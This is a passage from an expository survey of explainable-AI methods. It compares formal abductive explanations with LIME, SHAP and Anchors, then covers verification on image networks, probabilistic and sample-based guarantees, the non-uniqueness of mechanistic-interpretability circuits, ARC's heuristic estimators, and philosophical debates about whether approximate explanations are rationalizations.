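| Anchors | 24.0 → 73.9 | 13.9 → 73.0 | 6.6 → 70.1 |

The objection is therefore largely correct about the size of the problem. For Anchors on binarized networks, more than two thirds of the apparent failures depended on inputs that break a rule found in the data. But between a quarter and a third of Anchors rules still had a counterexample, as did 39% to 69% of LIME's explanations.

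SHAP's lead is less impressive than it looks. LIME and SHAP score every feature, and Yu and colleagues treated all the features whose scores supported the output as the explanation. A longer list is more likely to be sufficient, and a list of all the features always is. When Yu and colleagues reduced the correct explanations to minimal ones, they found that most contained superfluous features, often many.

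The background knowledge may also exclude too much. The rule about men outside families comes from an illustrative table of six people, only one of whom is such a man. It is false in general, since many men who live outside a family have never married. The rules from the full datasets rest on far more evidence, and on new data each was correct for about 99% of people on average. But the solver applies some 2,000 of them together, so quite a few real people could be exceptions to at least one, and the guarantee does not hold for them. They are likely to be people with unusual combinations of features, such as the first woman in the records to hold a particular job, and a wrong explanation may be hardest to notice in their cases.

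Yu and colleagues provide a partial safeguard, a second deletion procedure that removes rules one at a time and reports which ones an explanation needs. A person can read those few rules and reject the explanation if one of them is false.

Background knowledge can also change what an explanation means. Yu and colleagues describe a model with three yes-or-no features, a, b and c, that outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1. For the instance (1,1,0), the only AXp is {a,b}. If we also know that a and b are both 1 whenever c is 0, then {c} becomes an AXp, even though c = 0 counts against the output in this model. It is sufficient only because c = 0 implies that a and b are 1. Observational SHAP scores can similarly give weight to a feature that the model never uses. Both these scores and AXps that use background knowledge can therefore mislead someone who wants to know what the model relies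 on.

### Whether the test is fair to LIME

LIME's developers never claimed that its top features guarantee an output, and a counterexample far from the instance doesn't show that the linear fit was poor. For the two-feature model, a one-feature LIME explanation names feature 2 and fails the solver test when the neighborhood is wide, but names feature 1 and passes when it is very narrow. LIME correctly minimized its own error in both cases, so the test result depends on the neighborhood width, which has nothing to do with guarantees.

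Anchors is better suited to the solver test because it returns a rule, but a single exception makes the rule fail, even if it still meets its statistical guarantee.

The tests are still relevant to how people use these methods. Many of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed compared explanations by their top features. Someone who reads "income and debt" as *the reasons* for a refusal may well expect another applicant with the same income and debt to be refused too. The solver tests show that this inference is often unsafe, even after background knowledge excludes many unrealistic applicants. That is a good reason not to draw it from a LIME explanation, but it is only weak evidence that LIME fails at the task its developers set.

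### Tests on image networks

Solvers for trees can search the whole input space, but this is usually too slow for neural networks. Researchers instead use a connection to *adversarial examples*, slightly altered inputs that make a network change its output. *Logic-Based Explainability* points out that a set of features can change the output within a given distance of the original input exactly when some adversarial example within that distance alters only those features. Programs that verify a network's resistance to adversarial examples can therefore also verify explanations. The guarantee then covers only inputs close to the one being explained, which is one of several ways to relax it.

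Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, used such a verifier to test Anchors and SIS, another method that looks for a small set of pixels sufficient for the output. They explained 100 images from each of three collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). An explanation passed if no change within a small limit to the other pixels could change the network's output. The limit was 0.01 for digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for photographs, on the 0-to-1 brightness scale usual for such networks.

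| | Digits | Photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors: sufficient | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS: sufficient | 22% | 0% | 6% |
| Anchors: time per image | 0.6 s | 1.2 s | 0.1 s |
| SIS: time per image | 323 s | 554 s | 95 s |
| Verified explanation: time per image | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |

The objection about impossible inputs is much weaker here, because every counterexample is an image that a person could hardly tell from the original. The objection that the test ignores the methods' purpose is also weaker, because both methods are meant to find sets that are at least nearly sufficient. A defender of the methods could still reply that a verifier searches for the worst possible change, which ordinary camera noise would rarely produce.

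Anchors took about a second or less per image, while a verified explanation of a traffic sign took nearly three hours. But SIS took almost three times as long as the verified method on digits, and fewer than a quarter of its explanations passed.

To save time, Bassan and colleagues first work with a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave alike and track the error, so that the small network returns a range that always includes the original network's output. If a set of pixels is sufficient for the small network, it is also sufficient for the original, but the reverse isn't always true. When the small network isn't enough to determine whether a pixel can vary, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again, returning to the full network in the worst case. This reduced the average time by 36% to 56% and still produced minimal explanations.

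An explanation's length depends heavily on the limit. For the 784-pixel digit images, explanations averaged 59 pixels with a limit of 0.007, 153 with 0.010 and 219 with 0.012. Length therefore partly reflects the guarantee that the user requested, and is not a measure of how much of the image the network needs.

### How far the methods scale

Speed is often no longer an obstacle for models of tabular data. For Yu and colleagues' boosted trees, with 25 trees per class, computing an AXp took 80 milliseconds on average, compared with 98 for LIME and 351 for Anchors. Only SHAP was faster, at 6 milliseconds. On binarized networks with up to 64 neurons in a layer, computing an AXp took 0.2 seconds, while LIME took almost 16. On models of this size, logical methods can be faster than methods that must run the model thousands of times, despite their reputation for being slow.

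Ordinary neural networks for images remain difficult to explain with logical guarantees. The digit network that Bassan and colleagues explained in about two minutes has seven hidden layers of 200 neurons each, and the traffic-sign network that took hours has only two convolutional layers. The difficulty comes partly from the deletion algorithm, which needs a separate proof for every pixel, and each proof can be slow.

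A faster program would free many pixels at once, but it can't simply test them separately and combine the results. If either high income or high savings is enough for a loan, an applicant who has both can lose one and still be approved, but not both. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, solve this with bounds. For each rival class i, they compute an upper limit bᵢ on its lead over the correct class when no pixel varies, and the most that each pixel j could add to that lead, cᵢⱼ. It is safe to free a whole set of pixels A if

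bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every rival class i,

where the sum runs over the pixels in A. The program adds the pixels that use up the least of the available margin, recomputes tighter bounds and repeats.

Boumazouza and colleagues tried this on ResNet-2B, a network for CIFAR-10 photographs with five convolutional and two fully connected layers. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. A single round freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels because the first bounds were too loose. Repeated rounds freed 476 pixels on average and took about 32 minutes per image on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The limit on changes was 2/255 (about 0.008), roughly eight times the limit Bassan and colleagues used for photographs.

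The resulting explanations are sound, but they still contain more than half of the image. They are minimal only relative to the bounds, and because no exact method can process this network, nobody knows how many of the remaining pixels are superfluous. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because Boumazouza and colleagues report that the full procedure, which adds steps that should only free more pixels, freed 241 on average. ResNet-2B is small, with about 100,000 weights in its largest layer, while image networks in everyday use often have tens of millions in total.

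The gain was clearer on smaller networks, though not uniform. For a convolutional traffic-sign network, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues took 7 seconds, compared with 185 for VeriX+, a leading exact method, and returned slightly shorter explanations (322 pixels against 338). For a fully connected traffic-sign network, their method was also faster, but its explanations were longer (333 pixels against 313).

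Another way to save effort is to prove a guarantee about only one alternative class. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2026) argues that some errors matter far more than others. For example, mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is worse than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. In the paper's method, ViTaX, the user chooses one dangerous alternative. The program ranks the features by how strongly they affect the choice between that alternative and the correct class, then finds the longest run of top-ranked features that can all vary, within a set limit, without the alternative overtaking the correct class.

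If a set of features can vary safely, so can any part of it. ViTaX can therefore use binary search, which halves the range of possible lengths with each proof. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the search takes about 12 proofs, whereas the deletion algorithm would need one for every value or pixel. Wang and colleagues applied ViTaX to networks for digits, handwritten letters and traffic signs, and to one that helps steer a taxiing aircraft.

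The proof covers only the alternative that the user chose, so the network might still mistake the stop sign for something else. The ranking is also heuristic, and a poor one can fill the explanation with features that have little to do with the dangerous error, even though the proof remains valid.

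## Guarantees weaker than proof

A single counterexample refutes an abductive explanation (AXp), even if the model makes the same prediction for a billion other inputs that match the explanation. AXps are therefore often long, and nobody can compute them for large networks. Researchers have responded by weakening the guarantee, either by allowing some exceptions or by covering fewer inputs, so methods now range from heuristic to formal, with several kinds of guarantee in between.

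### Sufficient with high probability

Let v be the instance, S a set of features and D a probability distribution over inputs. S is a *probabilistic sufficient explanation* at threshold δ if

P(f(z) = f(v), given that z agrees with v on S) ≥ δ,

where z is a random input drawn from D. If δ is 1 and D gives every input some probability, S is sufficient in the logical sense. Anchors uses sampling to look for rules that meet a similar condition.

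Suppose a bank approves applicants who pass all ten of its checks and refuses everyone else, and 99% of applicants pass each check, independently of the others. An approved applicant's only AXp contains all ten checks. At δ = 0.95, any five are enough, because a random applicant passes the other five with probability 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951. The explanation is half as long, but the bank refuses about one in 20 of the people who match it. There are 252 such sets of five checks, and the definition gives no basis for choosing among them.

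Readers may be able to use only about five features. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle only four or five interacting variables at once.

If all four inputs to the two-feature model are equally likely, fixing feature 1 of the instance (1,1) preserves the output with probability 1. Fixing feature 2 preserves it with probability 1/2, the same as fixing nothing, so lowering δ gives no reason to include feature 2.

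Using a distribution also addresses the complaint that counterexamples may not match any real person, since a realistic D gives such inputs little weight. But we have to estimate D from data, and the estimate is likely to be least accurate for unusual people.

These explanations are hard to compute. A single counterexample refutes a claim of sufficiency, but calculating a probability means weighing every matching input. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, point out that this is NP-hard even for naive Bayes, one of the simplest probabilistic classifiers. Koriche and Bounia report that, when all inputs are equally likely, deciding whether a neural network has an explanation of a given size is NP^PP-hard. NP^PP contains Σ₂ᵖ, the complexity class of the same problem for AXps.

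The deletion algorithm also becomes unreliable, because fixing more features can lower the probability. Suppose a bank approves anyone with high income or high savings, each of which half of all applicants have, independently. One approved applicant has low income and high savings. With nothing fixed, the probability of approval is 3/4. Fixing only the low income reduces it to 1/2, and fixing only the high savings raises it to 1. At δ = 0.7, no features need to be fixed. But if the algorithm starts with both fixed and frees savings first, the probability drops to 1/2, so it fixes savings again. It then frees income and returns savings as the explanation.

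Wang and colleagues avoid the hardest calculation by using the *expected prediction*, the model's average score when only the features in S are known. They look for the set of at most k features with the highest expected prediction, so the user chooses a length instead of δ. For some combinations of model and distribution, such as decision trees with a suitable model of the data, a program can compute this average quickly and exactly. It also gives a lower bound on the probability that the decision stays the same:

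(expected prediction − T) / (U − T),

where T is the score needed for a positive decision and U is the highest score possible with S fixed. If T is 0.5, U is 1 and the expected prediction is 0.9, the decision stays the same with a probability of more than 0.8. The average also distinguishes a narrow pass from a confident one, which the probability of an unchanged decision does not.

### Features that matter across all inputs

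An explanation that suits one applicant may be a poor guide to the model's other decisions. In an example by Koriche and Bounia, income alone nearly settles one refusal, but decisions in general depend on income together with the ratio of debt to income. Their paper therefore looks for a small set of features K that determines the output across the whole distribution. They draw an input x from D, draw a second input z that agrees with x on K, and define the *global relevance* of K as

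P(f(x) = f(z)).

In the two-feature model, feature 1 has a global relevance of 3/4. The outputs always agree for the half of the inputs where feature 1 is 1, and they agree half the time for the inputs where it is 0. Feature 2 has a relevance of 1/2, and the empty set has a relevance of 3/8.

This averaging makes the problem easier. Adding a feature can never lower global relevance, and Koriche and Bounia found an algorithm that only has to query the model. It treats the model as a sum of components, each depending on a set of features. It estimates which components are large by querying pairs of inputs that share some values, then uses those components to choose K. With whatever confidence the user requests, such as 99%, K's global relevance is within ε of the highest that any set of at most k features can achieve.

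The running time grows polynomially with the number of features but also depends on the factor (ck/ε)ᵏ, where c is the largest number of values any feature can take. For yes-or-no features, k = 5 and ε = 0.1, this factor is ten billion, so the worst-case guarantee is practical only for very short explanations or low accuracy.

In experiments on neural networks, the algorithm found the best set more often than a greedy method that adds one feature at a time, especially for larger k. A greedy method can miss features that matter only in combination. For example, the function XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If all four input pairs are equally likely, either input alone has a relevance of 1/2, the same as the empty set, but together they have a relevance of 1.

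The guarantee assumes that the features are independent and that every combination of values can occur. Real data often violate this. For example, the solver's married man who had never married could not exist. Also, K identifies the features that determine the output but not how the model uses them.

### Exact for a sample

Allowing exceptions is one way to weaken a guarantee. Another is to allow none, but check only a finite sample of inputs. Létoffé and colleagues define a set S as sufficient relative to a sample if

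for every input x in the sample: if x agrees with v on S, then f(x) = f(v).

An explanation is again a sufficient set of features, none of which can be dropped. The sample can be the training data or the altered inputs that a tool such as LIME or SHAP generates.

A program can check such an explanation by reading through the sample once. For the digit images in the comparison of SHAP with nuSHAP, this takes at most 2,930 × 784 comparisons, or about 2.3 million, which is trivial for a computer. The deletion algorithm works as it does for AXps.

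Sufficiency in the sample doesn't logically imply sufficiency outside it. If no one else in the bank's records has exactly the applicant's income, income alone counts as sufficient, however the model uses it. But if two applicants in the sample match on S and get different decisions, S isn't sufficient for the model either.

Random sampling can support a statistical conclusion. Suppose 300 applicants, drawn at random from those who match S, all get the same decision as the instance. We can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all matching applicants get a different decision. But this holds only if S was chosen before anyone looked at those 300. A program that searches the same records for a short set without exceptions tends to find sets that look better than they are. A user who wants this assurance should therefore test the explanation on fresh data.

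### Circuits inside a network

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find the algorithm that a network has learned. They often look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that produces some behavior. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define a circuit as a set of neurons and connections that includes at least one path from input to output. Its error is

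the share of test inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the network's,

measured after removing everything outside the circuit.

A low error shows where a behavior might come from, but not how the circuit produces it. To test an explanation of how, researchers propose an algorithm and match its variables to groups of neurons. They then run the network on one input, replace a group's activity with its activity on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the *interchange accuracy*. Both tests use samples of inputs, so they don't prove anything about other inputs.

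Méloux and colleagues asked whether these tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network is small enough for a computer to list all its circuits, and XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

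They found 85 circuits with zero error. These circuits had an average of about 536 interpretations each, where an interpretation assigns each neuron a logical operation that fits its activity. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that could implement them. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange accuracy, with 159 different matches between variables and neurons.

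As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by one connection, and two explanations count as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But the two XOR algorithms are rival accounts of what one network does, and the test could not distinguish between them. This is more troubling than finding several AXps for one output, which can all be true because each is only a set of features sufficient for that output. Accounts of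 how a network reached its output can't both be right if they describe different steps.

Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because in these experiments simplicity never singled out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify any part it leaves out. They also consider the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict and control the network. They acknowledge toy networks differ drastically from large language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

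### The case that a network contains its own explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that this research is nevertheless a principled way to understand networks. A network that performs well on new data must have learned some structure in its training data. It produces each output by computing over what it has learned, so in their view these computations already form an implicit explanation of the output, which researchers can try to extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal version of this explanation the *ur-explanation* and argue that it is unique.

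An explanation is *behaviorally faithful* if it produces the same outputs as the network. Researchers can also aim for *explanatory faithfulness*, the degree to which the explanation's intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for an explanation in mechanistic interpretability:

- *Model-level*: it explains the network itself, not a larger product that adds tools, search or prompts.
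- *Ontic*: it refers to things that really exist in the network, not to abstractions that are merely convenient for prediction.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: it traces the steps from cause to effect without gaps, where a correlation or a general law would not be enough.
- *Falsifiable*: evidence could show that it is wrong.

LIME's linear formula fails the third condition because it summarizes how outputs vary without tracing any steps inside the model. An interpretation of a circuit can meet all four conditions and still be wrong, because they determine what kind of claim an explanation makes without testing whether it is true. The conditions make the field principled in that they give it a precise objective, but they don't provide a proof or even an error rate.

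The uniqueness claim is compatible with Méloux and colleagues' results, because a network may perform one definite computation even though thousands of accounts of it pass current tests. A complete list of activations would be perfectly faithful but useless to a human reader, so an explanation has to compress many activations into a few variables, and rival explanations can compress them differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts, purposes and desired precision. They also concede that the whole project rests on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn.

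### Estimates that presume independence

Researchers can also reason from a network's weights without claiming a proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a habit of mathematicians. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, the default estimate of their average product is

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y].

They call this the *presumption of independence*. A *heuristic estimator* is a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It always gives an answer and revises it when someone supplies a further argument, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof.

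Suppose a network's inputs a and b are independent standard normal variables. One neuron computes 0.6a + 0.8b and outputs the result if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. The sum has variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40. A second neuron has the same average output, and the next layer depends on the product of the two outputs. With no information about how the neurons are related, the estimator multiplies their averages and gets about 0.16.

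Someone might then point out that the second neuron has the same weights as the first, which means the two outputs are always equal. Their product is then the square of one output, which averages exactly 0.5, so the estimate rises from 0.16 to 0.5. If the second neuron's weights are 0.8 and −0.6 instead, the two sums are independent and the original 0.16 is correct. The estimator doesn't run the network on sample inputs in either case.

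An estimate can be badly wrong if it misses a relationship between the quantities involved. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a circuit that outputs 1 if exactly one of two AND gates outputs 1. If all the gates are treated as independent, each AND gate has a 3/8 chance of outputting 1, so the circuit's estimated chance of outputting 1 is 2 · (3/8) · (5/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. The true figure is 25%, because the AND gates share an input and tend to output the same value.

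A valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the estimate has moved away from it. Someone could therefore mislead by choosing which valid arguments to present.

In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer describes a heuristic as a quantitative approximation that may lack a rigorous justification. "Heuristic" in this sense has little to do with LIME's reliance on samples. The Center, an AI safety research group where Christiano and colleagues wrote their paper, wants estimators to be *mechanistic*, which roughly means that they never assume unseen behavior resembles behavior already seen.

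Winer illustrates this with the numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 100, sampling gives an estimate of 100/1,000, or 0.1, on the assumption that the other numbers follow the same pattern. Winer's mechanistic estimator gives 100/2³⁰, or about 0.0000001, on the presumption that the other scores are unrelated and average zero.

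### The motive and the state of the work

Christiano and colleagues expect formal proof to be impossible for many questions about modern machine learning. A proof has to rule out every overlooked correlation, while an estimate only has to account for the important ones. Sampling usually misses very rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, but an argument about the structure of the computation might do it quickly. The Center hopes to use such arguments to estimate how often an AI system would behave catastrophically, even if no test has triggered the behavior.

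In 2022, no known estimator had all the properties that Christiano and colleagues wanted, such as consistent sums and respect for proofs. The clearest success since then has been with networks that have random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimate a network's average output by calculating the approximate means and correlations of its activations layer by layer, with higher-order terms for more precision. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

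Wu and colleagues also proved that, at high precision and fixed depth, their method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and bounds the average error over random weights, so it gives no bound for any particular network. Trained networks also differ greatly from random ones.

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (June 2026) acknowledges that the methods break down as networks get deeper and that even tiny trained networks are difficult. The Center opened a public contest to improve the methods, starting with random networks of eight hidden layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase offered $100,000 in prizes and closed to submissions on October 17, 2026.

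The Center's guiding conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for any type of network and any precision, some mechanistic estimator performs at least as well as sampling when the two are compared on random networks of that type. A summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could give mechanistic interpretability a formal definition. Researchers could then judge an account of a network by how well it predicts the network's average behavior. The rival XOR explanations have not been tested this way.

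An estimator for trained networks would also need arguments that describe the structure training added. Winer writes that the Center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

Christiano returned to lead the Center in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the work as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less likely than not. He puts the chance of achieving the most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

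## Whether an approximate explanation is a rationalization

Most of the explanations that people actually receive come with neither a proof nor a known margin of error, and some critics conclude that they aren't explanations at all. A person who decides for one reason may afterwards give another that sounds better. The critics think that post hoc methods supply reasons of this sort for the outputs of models. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the *rationalization objection*. It runs roughly as follows:

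1. A post hoc method builds a second system to explain the model.
2. That system doesn't work as the model does, and its outputs match the model's only in part.
3. A genuine explanation reports what actually produced the output.
4. The method therefore offers a rationalization, a story that makes the output seem reasonable.

Fleisher quotes Babic and colleagues, who warned in 2021 that post hoc explanations in health care are "fool's gold" and provide only "ersatz understanding". Fleisher thinks the critics would do better to make the weaker claim that such explanations don't give people a *significant degree* of understanding. This claim is easier to defend and, if true, would still make the methods unfit for their purpose.

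### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin uses "explanation" in the field's most common sense, to mean a separate model meant to reproduce most of a black box's behavior. Such explanations, Rudin writes, "must be wrong". Suppose a bank explains a neural network with a short list of rules. If the rules match the network's output for every applicant, the bank can use the rules and doesn't need the network. If the outputs differ for some applicants, the rules misdescribe the network in those cases.

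This is a good argument against surrogates for a whole model, but an explanation can be entirely true without being complete. The rule "If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1" is true of every input to the two-feature model, yet it can't replace the model because it doesn't give the output when feature 1 is 0.

Rudin also argues that if a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box. But for any single applicant, the bank can run both systems and discard the explanation if their outputs differ. This check can't detect a surrogate that reaches the same output by relying on different features.

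Rudin gives an example of this from criminal justice. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could reproduce most of the outputs with the rule that a person is likely to be arrested because they are black. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

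This mistake is more likely with some methods than others. A surrogate fitted only to real people's records can't reliably separate features that usually occur together. LIME alters features separately, so on tabular data a feature that the model never uses gets a score of about zero. But LIME requires querying the model, which outsiders often can't do with a proprietary tool.

### Methods that build no imitation

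The first two steps of the objection describe surrogates well, but many post hoc methods don't need a second system. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) list several quantities that explanation methods compute, including the model's derivative, the closest input with a different label, and SHAP values. The definition of each refers only to the model, the instance and sometimes a distribution of inputs.

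For the instance (1,1) of the two-feature model, changing feature 1 alone gives an output of 1.5, the exact SHAP scores are 0 and 0.25, and the abductive explanation is feature 1. Anyone can check these answers against the model's four rows. Kernel SHAP fits a linear formula, but only to estimate the SHAP scores.

The distinction depends partly on how people read the results. Han and colleagues proved that gradients and several other scores are also the coefficients of a best-fitting linear surrogate in some neighborhood. Conversely, people can read LIME's coefficients as measurements. If all four inputs count equally, the best linear fit to the two-feature model does have coefficients of 0.5 and 1, but it would be false to claim that the model computes 0.5·x₁ + 1·x₂.

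So the objection doesn't hold for all post hoc methods. Its supporters can still argue that being true of the model isn't enough to make an explanation good. The SHAP score of 0.25 for feature 2 is correct, but changing feature 2 makes no difference to the output for (1,1), so citing the score as the reason for that output is a bad explanation. The objection therefore depends mainly on its third step, the requirement that an explanation identify what actually produced the output.

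### The requirement that explanations be true

Philosophers of science have traditionally required everything in an explanation to be true, a condition they call *factivity*. As Páez notes in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, discredited theories would seem to count as explanations without this condition. The phlogiston theory, for instance, would explain fire even though it attributed burning to a substance that doesn't exist.

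Páez argues that explanations of opaque models usually can't meet this condition. A true explanation in the traditional sense requires access to the model's inner workings or to all the factors that determine its output. Knowing the general design of a neural network isn't enough to explain a particular decision, and even someone who examines all its weights can't trace the decision back through the hidden layers.

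Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue in a 2021 paper, discussed in Páez's *Axe the X in XAI*, that complexity never makes anything unexplainable. They say one can explain how a network classified an image by listing all its weights and the pixel values, then deducing the output. Páez objects that such a list describes a single artifact, whereas a scientific law has to be general. People also can't understand how the weights relate to the original features, because the effect of changing one input depends on the values of all the others. Finally, Páez says that nobody can verify which weights produced the output, since many different settings would give an equally accurate model.

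The last point is weak. Anyone who has the trained network can read its weights, and they aren't uncertain just because training could have produced different ones. Weights are hard to relate to features, so people can't understand the complete true account. But they don't have to settle for a false one, because a short, partial statement can also be true. An abductive explanation is one example, although nobody can yet compute one for large networks.

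Páez proposes making understanding the goal instead of explanation, since understanding may not require complete truth. A subway map distorts distances and the course of the tunnels, but it helps passengers because it shows the right lines, stations and connections. Páez calls such representations "true enough" for their purpose, a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. A surrogate meant to provide understanding should be as faithful to the model as possible and suit its users, and its limits should be fully disclosed.

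In the later chapter, Páez ties understanding to success in use. People who understand a system can say what would happen if something changed, and may be able to repair or improve it. This guards against mistaking the feeling of understanding for understanding, but it also brings back much of the truth requirement. Páez rejects that requirement partly because many what-if statements are impossible to verify, as is often the case with the climate or the economy. But when people can query an AI model, they can usually verify such statements easily by changing the input and running the model again.

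In one of Páez's examples, someone who thinks vandals burned down a house, when faulty wiring did it, doesn't understand why the house burned down. In another, an engineer who uses Newton's physics to explain why a bridge collapsed may understand the collapse well, even though the theory is strictly speaking false. Critics of LIME think its explanations are like the story about vandals, while its defenders compare them to Newton's physics.

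### The comparison with scientific models

Fleisher's defense relies on *idealizations*, the deliberate falsehoods that scientists put into their models. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects for these effects and is more accurate, but students who learn only the simpler law still understand something about gases. Biologists use a stronger idealization to explain why vampire bats share blood with others that failed to feed. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions leave out the effects of chance and sex, and the model shows how sharing can benefit each bat in the long run.

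According to Fleisher, idealizations help in three ways. They make a model simple enough to grasp. They flag factors that make no real difference by setting them to an obviously false value, such as zero. They let people focus on one causal pattern by suppressing others that are just as real. Fleisher finds all three in LIME. Its linear formula is simple, it grays out the parts of an image that hardly matter, and it leaves out large changes to the input because applicants usually want to know about changes they could make. A LIME explanation can therefore provide significant understanding even if it works differently from the model and sometimes disagrees with it.

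Mittelstadt and colleagues, whom both Páez and Fleisher discuss, had noticed the same similarity but drawn the opposite conclusion. They warned that a local approximation can mislead anyone who doesn't know where it stops being reliable. Physicists know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure, but a loan applicant who receives a LIME explanation doesn't know where it fails.

Fleisher acknowledges that a distortion can make a model simple without making it good. Scientists trust an idealized model because it predicts well and fits the evidence, and Fleisher wants people to judge LIME by the same standard. Many current uses may fail that standard, since explanation methods often disagree and people can manipulate some of them. Fleisher claims only to have shown that success is possible in principle.

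Fleisher also limits the defense. A bank that refuses a loan may owe the applicant a justification, and if the bank cites low income, "it had better be true that this is what drove the decision". In such cases Fleisher largely agrees with the critics about what an explanation must do. An idealization could still be acceptable, but only if it is accurate about the factor the bank cites.

### Sullivan's test

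Some idealizations fail. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM used a model of nitrogen pollution that treated nitrogen from farms as spreading much farther than nitrogen from roads, which it limited to 5 kilometers to save computation. The institute later removed the limit because it put too much of the blame on farms. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) uses the case to show that the important question is which falsehoods a model contains. The paper's test, whose name is short for "separating idealization from deceptive explanations", has four steps.

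The first step is to settle the purpose of the explanation in its context. LIME, for example, was developed to establish trust. But patients may trust a diagnosis without understanding it, while other people trust a decision only once they know the reasons.

Next, researchers identify the *idealization practice* and justify it for that purpose. Sullivan assumes that XAI methods aim at *minimalist idealization*, which distorts only factors that make no difference to the result, so that the factors that matter stand out. The standard example is the ideal gas law, which leaves out interactions between molecules because they barely affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature at low pressure and high temperature.

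They then turn the ideals behind the practice into *rules* that an experiment can check. Write b for the black box and e for the explanation model. Sullivan considers three possible rules:

- *Map*: b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- *Elimination*: removing any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the black box's output unchanged.
- *Probability*: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t.

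The last step concerns the *user-facing explanation*. The people who receive it should understand its purpose and know that it is an idealization. A method can pass the other steps and still fail this one, for instance if a company selects the explanations its customers will find agreeable.

In the two-feature model, the choice of rule changes which feature LIME selects. Suppose a user asks LIME for a single feature to explain the instance (1,1). With all inputs weighted equally, LIME selects feature 2, and the best formula is 0.25 + x₂. With a very narrow neighborhood, it selects feature 1, and the formula is 1.5 − 0.5·x₁.

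| Explanation | Same output as the model everywhere? | Output unchanged when the unnamed feature changes? | Inputs it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, equal weights: feature 2 | No | No | 0 of 4 |
| LIME, very narrow: feature 1 | No | Yes | 3 of 4 |
| Abductive explanation: feature 1 | Gives no output for two inputs | Yes | Both of the two it covers |

With equal weights, LIME drops the one feature that makes a difference to this output, much as the nitrogen model understated the effect of the roads. The narrow version distorts the model only at (0,0). That doesn't affect the explanation of (1,1), so the narrow version is a reasonable idealization under the elimination rule.

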